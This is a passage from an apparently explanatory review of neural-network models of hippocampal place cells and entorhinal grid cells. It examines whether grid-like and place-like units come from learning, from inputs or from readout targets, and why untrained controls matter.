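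Some of the grid pattern remains after random weighting. Neher and colleagues based their simulated grid cells on recordings and gave 87% of them average spacings of about 39 or 48 cm. The population's activity at one position had almost no similarity to its activity 20 to 28 cm away, but the similarity rose again at about 45 cm. A random sum of these cells' activity has the same second peak in its correlations, so a cell that receives this sum and has a field in one place is more likely than usual to have another about 45 cm away. The bell-shaped kernel used earlier to calculate the number of fields has no second peak.

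*What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* notes that the extra fields in grid-to-place models often have six-fold symmetry, unlike the fields of recorded place cells. *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* finds that place cells driven by grid-like inputs can produce many field arrangements, but only a vanishingly small fraction of all conceivable ones. A place-like unit with random weights on grid-like inputs could therefore have partly regular fields. This regularity would come from the inputs, so it would not show that the unit had learned a lattice.

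Changing the inputs can also move a place field, even if the weights stay fixed. In one simulation, researchers changed the firing rates of individual grid fields without moving the grid lattices. Many place fields moved, often to locations where the cell already had a weaker peak. The new field was a median of 23 cm from the nearest of up to three such peaks, compared with 33 cm when the researchers paired maps from different cells.

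### Field size with and without learning

Neher and colleagues compared field sizes in several models of this kind. Fields averaged 627 cm² in the granule-cell model and 290 cm², with 1.1 fields per cell, in a related CA3 model with random weights. A model that learned its weights through competition had fields of 350 cm² and 1.2 fields per cell. Both values fall between those of the two random models, so neither the size nor the number of fields shows whether a model has learned.

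All these fields are much smaller than those recorded in CA3, which average more than 1,200 cm². To test whether better weights would help, Neher and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for the most robust weights for a given field. It found weights for a round field with a radius of 35 cm, but the field broke down when they removed a small fraction of the grid cells. The main obstacle is the periodic input, because the weights have to include positions inside the field where the grid cells' activity is very different and exclude positions outside it where the activity is similar to that inside.

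Fields of realistic size appeared when only about a sixth of the inputs were grid cells. The other inputs were random maps smoothed with a 6 cm kernel, which Neher and colleagues used to represent the many entorhinal neurons that are only weakly tuned to space. During learning, fixed random connections through the dentate gyrus drove the model's CA3 cells, which had several small fields. Afterwards, the learned connections drove them, and they typically had fewer and larger fields. The cells therefore did not need learning to have fields. Learning changed the size and number of the fields, though part of the change may come from the switch to a different pathway.

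Neher and colleagues also removed inputs after learning. Without the grid cells, fewer CA3 cells were active and their fields were larger. Removing all the inputs representing the lateral entorhinal cortex, none of which were grid cells, made the fields smaller and more numerous. The weights were the same in both tests, so the differences came from the inputs.

*Place cell maps slowly develop via competitive learning and conjunctive coding* gives learning a larger role. In its model, 3,000 granule cells receive input from 300 grid cells and 300 landmark-tuned cells through initially random weights. Competitive learning then increases the number of granule cells with a single field, which is meant to explain a similar gradual increase among recorded cells. Because the weights start out random, the number of single-field cells before learning is the right baseline for judging how much learning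 added.

### What recurrent connections add

In a second model, Neher and colleagues gave each CA3 neuron a narrow bump of spatial input, with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and connected neurons whose bumps were close together. As the animal leaves a neuron's bump, neighbouring neurons keep exciting the neuron, so its field is wider than its input. The fields grew as the reach of the connections increased to about 20 cm. Longer connections had little effect on field size and made stable fields harder to produce.

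When the reach is zero, the model is equivalent to one without recurrent connections, and the input alone sets the size of the fields. If a neuron's activity were proportional to its input, the area above 20% of its peak would be about 160 cm². This is below the researchers' 200 cm² minimum for a place field, but the 5 cm smoothing in their analysis would enlarge it to about 410 cm². Smoothing can therefore account for part of the measured field size.

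Recurrent connections have different effects in the two CA3 models. In Neher and colleagues' model, the inputs determine where the fields are, and the recurrent connections widen them. The strengths of these connections depend on the distances between the fields, so the wiring already contains a map of the arena, and the model does not show what random recurrent connections can do. Breffle and colleagues' network has no such map, and its recurrent connections help create fields where no location input peaks.

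### Reservoir networks

A reservoir network is a recurrent network whose internal connections keep their random values while training adjusts only the output weights. Physical systems can also serve as the reservoir. *Reservoir Computing in robotics* (2022), a review, covers examples that include a bucket of water and the soft bodies of robots.

Breffle and colleagues' network resembles a reservoir with sensory input and no trained output. Its neurons have a short memory, with a membrane time constant of 40 ms. The animal runs 2 cm in that time, so activity mostly reflects its current position, and the fields are similar in both running directions. A reservoir that retained its inputs for a second would mix signals from half the track, and its fields would probably depend on the direction of travel.

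In an open arena, a reservoir with a short memory that receives only velocity should show at most the weak wall tuning described earlier for untrained recurrent networks. On a track, tuning to elapsed time can look like a place field if every run starts at the same end and has the same speed. For example, a unit that is most active half a second after the start would appear to have a field at 25 cm when the animal runs at 50 cm per second, and at 50 cm when it runs twice as fast. Breffle and colleagues checked for this by combining runs at normal and double speed, and found that their neurons' activity carried significantly more information about place than about time.

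*From implicit learning to explicit representations* (2022) uses a reservoir to argue that a model can solve a simple alternation task without an explicit, pre-encoded representation of memory. Solving such a task, like the success of Luo and colleagues' decoders, does not show that any single unit has a compact field.

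## Grid patterns that come from inputs and training targets

Some trained networks contain units with clear hexagonal maps that score higher than filtered noise. Training produced these lattices, but their form comes largely from the place-cell signals researchers supplied, either as inputs or as the readout target. Networks trained on other targets usually track position just as well without grids. This dependence cannot be detected with an untrained control, because a readout target has no effect until training begins.

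### Why place-cell signals contain waves

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, pointed out that several very different networks share one sub-problem. Each has a layer of hidden units, and a set of weights has to turn their activity into the activity of simulated place cells. Let P be a table with a row for each position in the arena and a column for each place cell. Let G be the same kind of table for the hidden units, and W the weights. Training then tries to reduce the error

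E = ‖P − GW‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the target activity and the network's output. For any given G, the best weights are the least-squares solution, W = (GᵀG)⁻¹GᵀP. Sorscher and colleagues also assume that the hidden maps are orthonormal, meaning that they all have the same overall size and do not overlap. The error then equals a constant minus

Tr(GᵀCG), where C = PPᵀ

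The table C records how similar the place-cell activity is at every pair of positions. The hidden maps that maximize this quantity are the leading principal components of the place-cell signals, or mixtures of those components. The leading principal components are the patterns that reproduce as much of the signals as possible.

If all the place cells have the same field shape and cover the floor evenly, the similarity between two positions depends only on their separation. The principal components are then plane waves, which look like parallel stripes. Write k for a wave's frequency, an arrow that points across the stripes and whose length is 2π divided by the wavelength. Multiplying C by a wave gives

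Σ_y C(x − y) cos(k·y) = Ĉ(k) cos(k·x)

so the wave keeps its shape and only its size changes. This is exact in an arena without edges and approximate in a room with walls. The factor Ĉ(k) is proportional to the squared strength of frequency k in a single place field.

During learning, the map g of a single unit changes according to

dg/dt = Cg − λg

where λ stops the map from growing without limit. Each wave in the map grows at a rate that depends on its own Ĉ(k), so the strongest waves in the place-cell signals eventually dominate.

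### From a ring of waves to a hexagonal lattice

The shape of the place fields determines which waves are strongest. A Gaussian bump consists mostly of low frequencies, so the longest waves that fit in the arena dominate. In a square arena these waves run parallel to the walls, and adding one in each direction makes a square lattice.

A centre-surround field, by contrast, has a ring of suppression around its centre. Over long distances the centre and the surround cancel, so the lowest frequencies are weak. The highest frequencies are also weak because the field is smooth. Intermediate frequencies are the strongest, and because the field is round, they are equally strong in every direction and form a ring on a two-dimensional frequency plot.

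For example, suppose the centre is a bump with standard deviation σ and the surround is a bump twice as wide with the same total volume. The strength of frequency k is then proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

which is greatest when k is 0.96/σ. If σ is 12 cm, the strongest waves are 78 cm long, and a hexagonal lattice built from them has a spacing of 91 cm. Both lengths are proportional to σ, so a researcher who chooses the width of the target fields also chooses the spacing of the grid.

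The ring does not favour a hexagonal lattice by itself, because every mixture of waves on the ring fits the target equally well. In simulations without further constraints, Sorscher and colleagues obtained irregular patterns with a typical spacing but no lattice. They then added a penalty for negative activity and expanded it in powers of g. The terms up to g² do not change the kind of pattern that wins, but the cubic term does. Written in terms of frequencies, it is

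∫∫∫ ĝ(k) ĝ(k′) ĝ(k″) δ(k + k′ + k″)

where the factor δ removes every combination of three waves whose frequencies do not add up to zero. Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle. The penalty therefore favours three equally strong waves with stripes at 60 degrees to one another, and where their peaks coincide they form a hexagonal lattice.

A ban on negative activity has this effect because a hexagonal lattice needs the smallest added constant, relative to its variation, to become non-negative. Three such waves of amplitude 1 add up to a hexagonal lattice that ranges from −1.5 to 3, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Making it non-negative takes a constant of 1.5, or 1.22 standard deviations. A single wave needs 1.41 standard deviations, and a square lattice made of two waves needs 2.

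Rectified units, whose activity cannot be negative, meet this condition, as do other units whose response curve is asymmetric between positive and negative inputs. Units with the symmetric tanh curve do not. The equations also closely resemble those of older circuit models, with the similarity table C in place of the connections that modellers set by hand to produce grids.

The size of the arena can also produce misleading ratios between grid spacings. In a square box with periodic edges, the lowest available frequencies have relative lengths of 1, √2, 2, √5 and √8. With Gaussian place cells and many hidden units, the simulated grid spacings cluster at the values matching these frequencies, and several neighbouring clusters differ by a factor of about 1.4. Real groups of grid cells have similar ratios, but Sorscher and colleagues attribute the match in their model to the box and doubt that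 the same effect explains the ratios in the brain.

### Grids without navigation

In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs using non-negative principal component analysis*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) had already obtained grids from a network that receives no velocity input and does not have to predict where the animal will go next. One layer of weights connects simulated place cells to output units. A Hebbian learning rule strengthens a weight when the units at both ends are active together, and an additional step keeps the output units from all learning the same pattern. Together these approximate a principal component analysis of the place-cell activity. The output units developed square lattices when the weights were unrestricted and hexagonal ones when the weights had to be non-negative.

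Sorscher and colleagues trained this network alongside two that do track position from velocity: a simple recurrent network and a copy of Banino and colleagues' more complex one. The grid pattern depended on the place-cell signal and the constraint, and hardly at all on which network they trained.

| Place-cell signal | Constraint | Maps in all three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Broad Gaussian fields | None | Square lattices |
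| Centre-surround fields | None | Irregular, roughly periodic patterns |
| Centre-surround fields | Non-negative | Hexagonal lattices |

Very narrow target fields, like those Banino and colleagues used, also gave irregular patterns. This helps explain why the units in their network only occasionally had hexagonal patterns.

Hexagonal patterns do not require place-like inputs either. *Learning place cells, grid cells and invariances with excitatory and inhibitory plasticity*, a 2018 modelling study, simulates a neuron whose excitatory and inhibitory connections both change while a rat explores a square arena for 10 hours. The researchers tested three kinds of input, including random maps with a fixed smoothness. In every case the inhibitory inputs were smoother than the excitatory ones, which can have an effect similar to a centre-surround field. The study shows each example neuron's map and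 grid score before and after the 10 hours, so readers can see directly what learning added. Few studies of grid-like units include this comparison.

### A sweep of more than 11,000 networks

In the sweep mentioned earlier, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often training on path integration produces grids. They varied the recurrent architecture, response curve, training algorithm, readout target, initialisation and seed. They could not test every combination, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. Grids would probably be even rarer in a random sample of settings.

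A network counted as successful at path integration if its position error was below 10 cm. Most networks met this standard, but few had even one unit with a grid score above 0.8.

Grids appeared almost exclusively in networks trained on the difference-of-softmaxes target, the centre-surround target in which each set of bumps is scaled to add up to one. Networks trained to output the animal's coordinates or Gaussian bumps learned to track position without developing grids. However, Cueva and Wei found rectangular lattices in networks that output coordinates, so the result may not hold for every training set-up.

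Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the published papers described the successful target as a difference of two Gaussians with equal heights, while the code subtracted two softmaxes. Networks trained on the target as described developed no grids. The plane-wave theory explains why. With equal heights, the two bumps cancel exactly at the unit's own place and leave only negative values around it. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre, a uniform pattern then has about 100 times the power of the waves on the ring. Subtracting softmaxes avoids this problem because it gives the centre and the surround the same total volume.

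They next varied the ratio of the two heights while keeping the widths fixed. According to the theory, lattices are possible only within a range of ratios spanning less than a factor of ten. No lattices appeared outside this range, as predicted, but most networks inside it did not develop them either. In a denser search of the range, only 1 of 1,086 runs had grid scores at least as good as those from the softmax target, though matching the best known target is a demanding standard. That run's height ratio was about 3.6, close to the ratio of 4 that equal volumes would give if the surround is twice as wide. Two runs with the same settings and different seeds scored poorly, so even favourable settings do not guarantee grids.

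The grid spacing increased with the width of the target fields, as the theory predicts. Within each network, spacings clustered around a single value, whereas the brain has several groups of grid cells with different spacings. The spacing in such a network is therefore not a valid prediction about the brain.

In another test, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the settings that worked best but made the targets more like real place cells. Each target unit had one field plus a random number of extra ones, three on average, and field widths ranged from 6 cm to 1 m. The networks still tracked position accurately but did not learn grids. Mixed widths spread the strongest waves over many frequencies, so the theory gives little reason to expect a lattice.

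### The dispute over readout targets

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grids emerge robustly "precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and do not emerge when it predicts they should not. On this view, the sweep mostly confirmed the theory, because many of its networks had targets for which the theory predicts no grids.

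In their 2023 reply, Schaeffer and colleagues said they objected to presenting grids as a natural result of path integration when the researchers had chosen a target that produces them, and that their criticism had never been about fine-tuning. They say the theory is about the frequencies in the target, since it includes no velocity and does not model how a recurrent network learns to track position.

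The two groups also disagree about how reliably the softmax target produces grids. The reply reported robust grids for target widths from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues had tested widths from 8 to 20 cm and found that grids disappeared at some of them. They repeated the test with 4,096 hidden units, as in the reply, and got the same result. The findings are compatible, because grids can be robust from 11 to 13 cm and still disappear at other widths between 8 and 20 cm. But in the example above, widths of 8 to 20 cm give waves between 52 and 131 cm long, all of which fit in the arena. The simplest form of the theory therefore predicts grids over the whole range, and the failures are evidence against the word "precisely".

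Gaussian targets were another point of disagreement. Sorscher and colleagues released code that produces square lattices with them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code uses an architecture similar to Banino and colleagues' and relies on dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training (half of them in this case). When they reduced the dropout or changed the training algorithm, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked position. So Gaussian targets can produce square lattices, but only when combined with other design choices that path integration does not require.

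The rejoinder also tested the claim that non-negative activity favours hexagons. Replacing tanh with a rectifier raised the hexagonal scores, as predicted, but raised the scores for square symmetry even more. The same networks contained both hexagonal and square lattices. One possible reason is that real networks violate the theory's assumptions. For example, trained networks have many units with the same spacing and nearly the same field positions, so their maps are far from orthonormal.

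Both groups accept that training a network to track position is not enough to produce hexagonal grids. In their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues call non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs "essential". Schaeffer and colleagues also find that networks with rectified units and a suitable softmax target can develop hexagonal grids. Both groups report that these networks produce only one group of grid-like units. They still disagree about how reliably grids appear when the theory allows them and about what the result implies for the brain, but the points they agree on are enough to make the readout target the most likely source of a unit's lattice.

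In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) examined place-cell activity from 320 recording sessions to test whether the brain has suitable targets. The similarity between the activity at two positions did not depend only on their separation, and the leading principal components were not periodic. The recordings also differed from samples of simulated place cells with identical, evenly spread fields by far more than chance would explain. Some difference was inevitable because no real population is perfectly uniform, but the missing periodic components are stronger evidence against the theory, which needs them to produce a lattice. Published recordings of the voltage inside place cells also showed no suppressed ring around the field. Sorscher and colleagues have suggested that the target may instead be the combined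 input from grid cells to a place cell, which Schaeffer and colleagues say no existing technique can measure.

A good fit to brain recordings is not conclusive either. In an earlier study, networks with softmax targets predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that these networks succeed because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives a linear regression more patterns to combine. They found that architectures with more varied activity had higher prediction scores, but they caution that this correlation is not strong evidence. Random networks can have varied activity too, so it would be useful to include an untrained control in such comparisons.

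### Grid-like units in networks without memory

A network does not need memory to learn grid-like maps from a place-cell target. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) trained a convolutional network to take a single camera image from an empty square room and output the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 head-direction cells for the place where the agent took the picture. The network had no recurrent connections or velocity input, and they shuffled the images, so it could not track position by adding up movements. It still developed maps that they describe as grid-like.

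Li and colleagues conclude that grid cells represent space effectively regardless of the senses or type of network involved. The shared training target is a simpler explanation, since their place cells were Gaussian bumps scaled to add up to one, as in Banino and colleagues' network. Li and colleagues also trained a version of that recurrent network with place cells that covered only part of the room, such as half or a tenth. The error still fell to a very low level, but they found no clear grid. The plane-wave theory predicts this, because the similarity between two positions no longer depends only on their separation.

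In the recurrent network, a low learning rate with strict limits on the size of each update produced hexagonal patterns, and a high learning rate produced square ones. When a two-dimensional map of handwritten digits or photographs replaced the room, the units had scattered spots of activity but no typical hexagonal grids. These results are hard to reconcile with the word "ubiquitous" in the paper's title.

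Their evidence for grids is also weak, because they describe no comparison with filtered noise or an untrained network. Their grid score subtracts the average correlation at 30, 90 and 150 degrees, whereas the usual formula subtracts the highest of the three. The ring in the earlier worked example, which scored 0.6 with the usual formula, would score 0.8 with theirs. They also try rings of several sizes and keep the best result. An untrained control would be especially informative here, because random weights should already give smooth maps when the input is camera images.

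### What path integration may add

In their eLife review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) give path integration a larger role. They argue that grid cells are an accurate code for position that also makes path integration easy and satisfies biological constraints such as non-negative firing. If accuracy and efficiency were the only goals, the best code would consist of place cells with one or more fields.

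Their main evidence is how the grids of different cells relate to one another. Methods that only encode position, such as non-negative principal component analysis, can produce hexagonal maps, but some of the lattices are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to others. Real grid cells in the same group have lattices that are shifted copies of one another, with the same orientation. According to the review, adding path integration to these methods makes the lattices share one orientation.

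Shifted copies of a lattice are useful for tracking movement. If cell B's lattice is cell A's shifted a short step north, an animal that takes that step from any of A's fields arrives in one of B's. The circuit can therefore use the same rule everywhere in the room. With irregular fields, it would need to learn a separate rule for each place.

Dorrell and Whittington also computed the best codes for a small number of neurons under different conditions. Their linear objective keeps rewarding greater separation between positions that the code already distinguishes well, whereas their nonlinear objective rewards separating positions that are still hard to tell apart.

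| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One group of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several groups of grid cells |

When neurons outnumber the positions they must distinguish, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. This agrees with *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, which describes a trained model that tracks position without grid cells. The researchers conclude that grid-like units in such models need additional tasks or constraints, though they do not rule out a role for grid cells in path integration.

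One such constraint is conformal isometry, which requires equal small steps in space to cause equal changes in the population's activity. *Hexagons all the way down* calls the link between grids and path integration in early trained networks "weak", and reports that 100% of the units in one model with this constraint were grid-like. But Dorrell and Whittington show that a constraint of this kind can also act as a filter that suppresses very low and very high frequencies. Combined with non-negative activity and a limit on total firing, it produces hexagonal maps even without path integration. A high percentage of grid-like units is therefore not evidence that a network learned them by navigating.

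The review and the rejoinder can be reconciled, because path integration may align the lattices of different units without causing each unit's hexagonal pattern. Grid scores cannot detect this alignment, because each score is calculated by comparing one unit's map with itself and does not depend on the lattice's orientation. To test the review's claim, researchers would have to compare lattice orientations across units in networks trained with and without path integration.

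Even when grids are aligned, networks may not use them to track position. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies of standard recurrent networks in which units with striped maps appear to do most of the tracking, and the networks can still track position without their grid-like units. eLife's editors also judged that the evidence for the path-integration account is "not yet as definitive" as the review sometimes suggests.

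### What an untrained control can and cannot detect

An untrained network receives inputs but has not been trained on its target, so an untrained control can test whether a grid pattern appears without the target's influence.

If the place-cell signals are inputs, as in Dordek and colleagues' network, random weights already combine the waves that make up those signals. With centre-surround inputs, each untrained unit has an irregular map with a typical spacing, and some of these maps will look roughly hexagonal. The untrained network's grid scores are therefore a baseline for what the inputs produce alone, and any increase after training is due to learning.

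If the place-cell signals are the training target, they affect the weights only through the training error. Two recurrent networks with the same seed and number of outputs are therefore identical before training, even if one will be trained on Gaussian bumps and the other on a difference of softmaxes, so they have the same untrained control. If only the softmax network develops grids, comparing it with this control shows that training produced them, but not whether they came from learning to navigate or from copying the frequencies in the target.

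A researcher can separate these explanations by keeping the navigation task and changing the target, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, or by keeping the target and removing the navigation. Sorscher and colleagues also trained networks to reproduce place-cell signals without velocity input, and these developed grids too. The quickest check, which requires no trained network, is to compute the principal components of the target signals and see whether the strongest waves form a ring at the spacing of the network's grid.

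## Recent models that report learned place-like and grid-like units, and their controls

Some recent models learn from simulated sensations or movement, without place-cell signals as inputs or targets. Their spatial units are therefore not copies of a pattern that researchers supplied, but some of the units might have passed the same tests before training. Three examples are the sensory models of Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues and Wang, Morris and colleagues, and the navigation model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, 2025). None of these papers describes an untrained control in its main text. *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues, 2021), an older study, does include one, comparing both trained and untrained networks with recordings from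 mice.

| Model | Input | Training objective | Test for units | What passed | Comparisons reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues | Smooth random sensory maps, partly hidden | Reconstruct the full input with little activity | More than 5 bits of spatial information | About 80% of active units, or 8% of all 1,000 | The input maps; other parameter settings |
| Wang, Morris and colleagues | Smooth random sensory maps, partly hidden; turning and speed | Predict the next sensory input | Information and field tests; grid score above 0.3 | 299.4 ± 4.9 place-like and 30.0 ± 19.2 grid-like units of 2,048 | Ten seeds; altered networks; counts during training |
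| Pettersen and colleagues | Velocity and a signal that identifies the room | Give the right position through a fixed decoder | None stated | No count | Units paired at random across rooms |
| Nayebi and colleagues | Velocity, plus the starting position | Output place-cell activity or coordinates | Grid score above 0.3; border score above 0.5; fit to mouse neurons | 21–24% of a layer grid-like and 16–20% border-like in the two best networks | Untrained networks; predictions from one mouse to another |

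### Filling in missing sensations

Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 1,000 hidden units. A simulated animal walks around a room 1 m square, and at each step the network receives the values of many smooth random maps at the animal's position. The program hides up to 20% of these values and adds noise, and the network is trained to output the complete set without noise. The training loss also includes an activity penalty equal to 200 times the average of the units' squared mean rates.

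In a typical setting, about 10% of the hidden units had a mean rate above 0.1 Hz after training, and about 80% of those carried more than 5 bits of spatial information. The researchers compare this with 0.29 bits for the input maps, an increase of at least 17-fold. But the hidden units have a rectifier and the input maps do not, so the comparison does not separate the effect of learning from the effect of a threshold.

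A random network with equally sparse activity could show the whole rise in spatial information. An on-off unit that is active over 1/32 of the floor has exactly 5 bits, whatever its weights. If a random unit's activity grows with how far its input exceeds a threshold, it reaches 5 bits with a threshold 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which makes it active over about 4.5% of the floor. For a fair comparison, the random units would have to be active over as much of the floor as the trained ones. Matching mean rates would not be enough, because doubling a unit's activity everywhere leaves its spatial information unchanged.

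Even without adjusted thresholds, a random network might contain a similar number of passing units. Non-negative maps with 0.29 bits vary by about 60% around their mean, so random weights also give each hidden unit a constant offset, typically about 1.6 times the standard deviation of its map. A unit with a large negative offset behaves as if it had a high threshold. By this estimate, about 14% of untrained units would have an effective threshold above 1.7 standard deviations. Some of those would never be active, leaving roughly a tenth of all units with more than 5 bits, compared with 8% after training.

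This calculation ignores the recurrent connections and the noise, so it can't replace running the untrained network, but it suggests that the number of place-like units is weak evidence of learning. Training may change the other units more, since most of them would be active over wide areas before training and are silent afterwards. When the researchers increased the penalty on activity, all the units that remained active passed the test, which is expected if sparse activity raises the scores.

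Another result is clearer evidence of learning. Place fields appeared only when the network received more than 100 sensory maps. A random sum of 50 maps is as smooth as a random sum of 500, so place fields in an untrained network should not depend on the number of maps in this way.

The 5-bit criterion also depends on the number of bins. If the animal spends equal time in N bins, a unit's spatial information cannot exceed log₂N. The paper gives a bin size of 30 cm for this score, but a 1 m room holds only about 11 such bins, which would limit the score to about 3.5 bits. The researchers presumably used smaller bins, and anyone repeating the analysis on an untrained network would need to know the actual bin size.

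The researchers also trained the network in 20 rooms in turn. The population's activity had a correlation of 0.71 between consecutive visits to the same room, compared with 0.16 between different rooms. The network's weights kept changing as it learned other rooms, so this result shows that learning preserved the maps. It does not show that learning created them, because a network with fixed random weights also recovers its maps.

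### Predicting the next sensation

Wang, Morris and colleagues gave their network 1,024 sensory maps, smoothed to widths between 6 and 12 cm, along with the animal's turning and speed. Half of the 2,048 units received this input directly, and the other half received signals only from other units. All biases stayed at zero, so the units had to limit one another's activity through inhibition.

The network described earlier had 58 grid-like units, well above the mean of 30.0 across ten seeds (standard deviation 19.2). The number of place-like units was far more consistent, at 299.4 ± 4.9. If every unit passed independently with a fixed probability, the standard deviation across seeds would be about 5 for the grid-like count and about 16 for the place-like count. The grid-like count varies more than that, which suggests that lattices form well in some networks and poorly in others.

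The place-like count varies less than it would if the units were independent. Units in a wide random layer are nearly independent, so this is hard to explain with random weights alone. Competition between units during training is a more likely cause. Tripling the number of units that receive direct input, from 512 to 1,536, raised the place-like count only from 263 to 313. If each of these units had a fixed chance of being place-like, the count should have risen much more, unless units without direct input accounted for many of the original 263.

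The test allows a place-like unit at most two fields, which also makes accidental place-like units less likely. Random maps as smooth as these inputs have about 15 to 60 peaks in an arena with 2.2 m sides, so an untrained unit with no bias would usually have too many fields to qualify. The researchers' chart of counts during training shows place-like units appearing first and grid-like units later, and it marks the step at which each count first exceeds five. This chart is the closest the study comes to an untrained control. It supports the view that training produced most of the place-like units, although maps averaged over training cannot give a precise starting count.

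Chance is also unlikely to explain the clearest lattices. Their mean spacing is 25.6 cm, so a complete lattice would have about 85 fields in this arena, and accidental hexagons are most common in maps with only a few fields. The inputs have no preferred spacing that the units could inherit. Still, the paper does not compare the grid scores with those of filtered noise, a comparison that Dorrell and Whittington cite as a reason to doubt the grid cells in Banino and colleagues' network. This comparison would be particularly useful for the 542 units that pass the lenient threshold of 0.1.

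When the researchers changed only the biases, letting the network learn them, no units passed the grid test, but place-like units still appeared among those with direct input. Negative biases can produce compact fields in place of inhibition, but grid-like lattices seem to need inhibition. If the learnable biases also started at zero, the two versions of the network were identical before training, so the difference must have arisen during training.

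The lattices also depend on the rule that each unit's outgoing connections are all excitatory or all inhibitory. Among units without direct input, removing this rule reduced the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. Removing it also changes the network's starting weights, so each version would need its own untrained control. Hiding more of the sensory input also prevented grid-like patterns, but removing the movement signals did not, perhaps because the network can infer movement from changes in sensory input.

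Changes to the arena reveal less about learning. In a maze of narrow corridors the lattices broke into pieces, and when the researchers removed a wall between two rooms, the two rooms' separate lattices merged. The abstract describes these results as "without retraining", but the researchers updated the weights 100,000 times in each phase. The walls also changed the sensory maps. The place fields stayed in corresponding positions in the open arena and the maze, but the sensory maps in both came from the same random values, so units with fixed random weights would probably keep many of their peaks too.

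Other recent work links prediction to grid-like units. The network in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* learns to track its position and to predict its future sensory state from its own movements. The researchers write that solving this problem efficiently compels the network to develop a structured representation. *Vector Quantization in the Brain* (2025) applies grid-like codes to world models, networks that predict how their surroundings will change. To show that prediction compels a network to form grids, researchers would need to test the same network before training and after training on a different objective.

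### A decoder that rewards single fields

Pettersen and colleagues trained a network on six rooms of different shapes. Its 500 recurrent units feed 100 output units, and its only inputs are velocity and a signal that identifies the room. It is not given its starting position, so it has to infer its position from how the walls restrict its movement.

The researchers do not train the output units to match place cells. Instead, a fixed decoder turns their activity into a position in two steps. If pᵢ is the activity of output unit i and x is the true position, the unit's centre is its average position weighted by its activity:

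μᵢ = E[pᵢx] / E[pᵢ]

The position estimate is then the average of all the centres, weighted by the units' current activity:

x̂ = Σᵢ pᵢμᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

This decoder favours compact fields. Suppose a unit has two equal fields at opposite ends of a 1 m track. Its centre is at 50 cm, so whenever it is active it pulls the estimate towards the middle of the track, away from the animal. A unit with one field pulls the estimate towards that field. The researchers chose the decoder to encourage place-like activity with few constraints on its shape, and they acknowledge that extracting only one centre per unit may limit what the network can learn. The readout therefore partly shapes the resulting fields, though less than a set of place cells would if used as the target.

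After training, the most active output units had single, roughly round fields, and the most active recurrent units resembled border cells. About half of the output units were silent in the square room. The researchers set no threshold for calling a unit place-like, so there is no count of place-like units to compare with an untrained network.

Their main control tested for remapping. They measured how similar each unit's maps were in two rooms, then did the same for randomly paired units. The results matched, so a unit's field in one room did not predict its field in the other. When the network returned to the first room, each unit's map was much more similar to its original map there than the maps of random pairs were to each other. This is good evidence of remapping, but random weights could also produce it, because the weights for different rooms start out independent. A better sign of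 learning is that a large proportion of these weights were negative after training, whereas positive and negative weights were equally likely at initialisation.

An untrained copy of this network would be especially informative because its recurrent weights start as the identity matrix. Before training, each recurrent unit keeps its previous activity, adds the new input and cannot fall below zero. If a unit's input weights add eastward movement and subtract westward movement, and the signal for the room barely affects it, its activity measures how far east the agent is of the westernmost point it has reached. Once the agent has touched the west wall, the unit indicates distance from that wall and is most active along the east wall.

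Without any training, such a unit is tuned to position and might pass a border test. It is an exception to the expectation that untrained recurrent networks quickly lose information about past movements. In most other units, the constant signal for the room would either push activity steadily upwards or hold it near zero.

### Predicting recordings from mice

Nayebi and colleagues judged networks mainly by how well they predicted the activity of real neurons. For this test they used existing recordings of 620 neurons from the entorhinal cortex of 12 mice in an arena with 1 m sides. They divided the arena into 400 bins, fitted each neuron's rate map as a weighted sum of the network units' maps on a random 20% of the bins, and tested the prediction on the other 80%. To estimate how good a prediction could be expected to be, they also predicted each mouse's neurons from those of other mice in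 the same way.

The study included an untrained version of every architecture, with hidden layers of the same size. Training improved the predictions in all of them, whether the training target was place-cell activity or coordinates. The best network had rectified units and gates that control how quickly its memory changes, and was trained to output place-cell activity. It captured nearly 100% of the variation that data from other mice could explain. The comparison with random weights makes this stronger evidence for learning than a count of place-like units after training.

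The earlier objection, that a high score can come from the variety of a network's activity, still applies. Schaeffer writes that deep networks may simply provide "higher-dimensional bases" for the regression. One model that Nayebi and colleagues tested was at a disadvantage because it had only nine components.

Their results partly address this objection. A model with as many components as simulated place cells captured only about half of the variation, well below the trained networks with rectified units, so more components are not enough by themselves. But giving trained and untrained networks the same number of units does not give them equally varied activity. A common measure of variety is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the activity's principal components. It equals 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten components, even in a network of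 thousands of units. Comparing trained and untrained networks with similar participation ratios would show how much of the improvement comes from variety.

Nayebi and colleagues also compared the distributions of grid and border scores in networks and mice. This test uses no regression, so the objection about variety does not apply. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares the proportion of network units that score above a threshold with the proportion of mouse neurons that do, and takes the largest difference across all thresholds. A distance of 0.122 means the two proportions differ by at most 12.2 percentage points.

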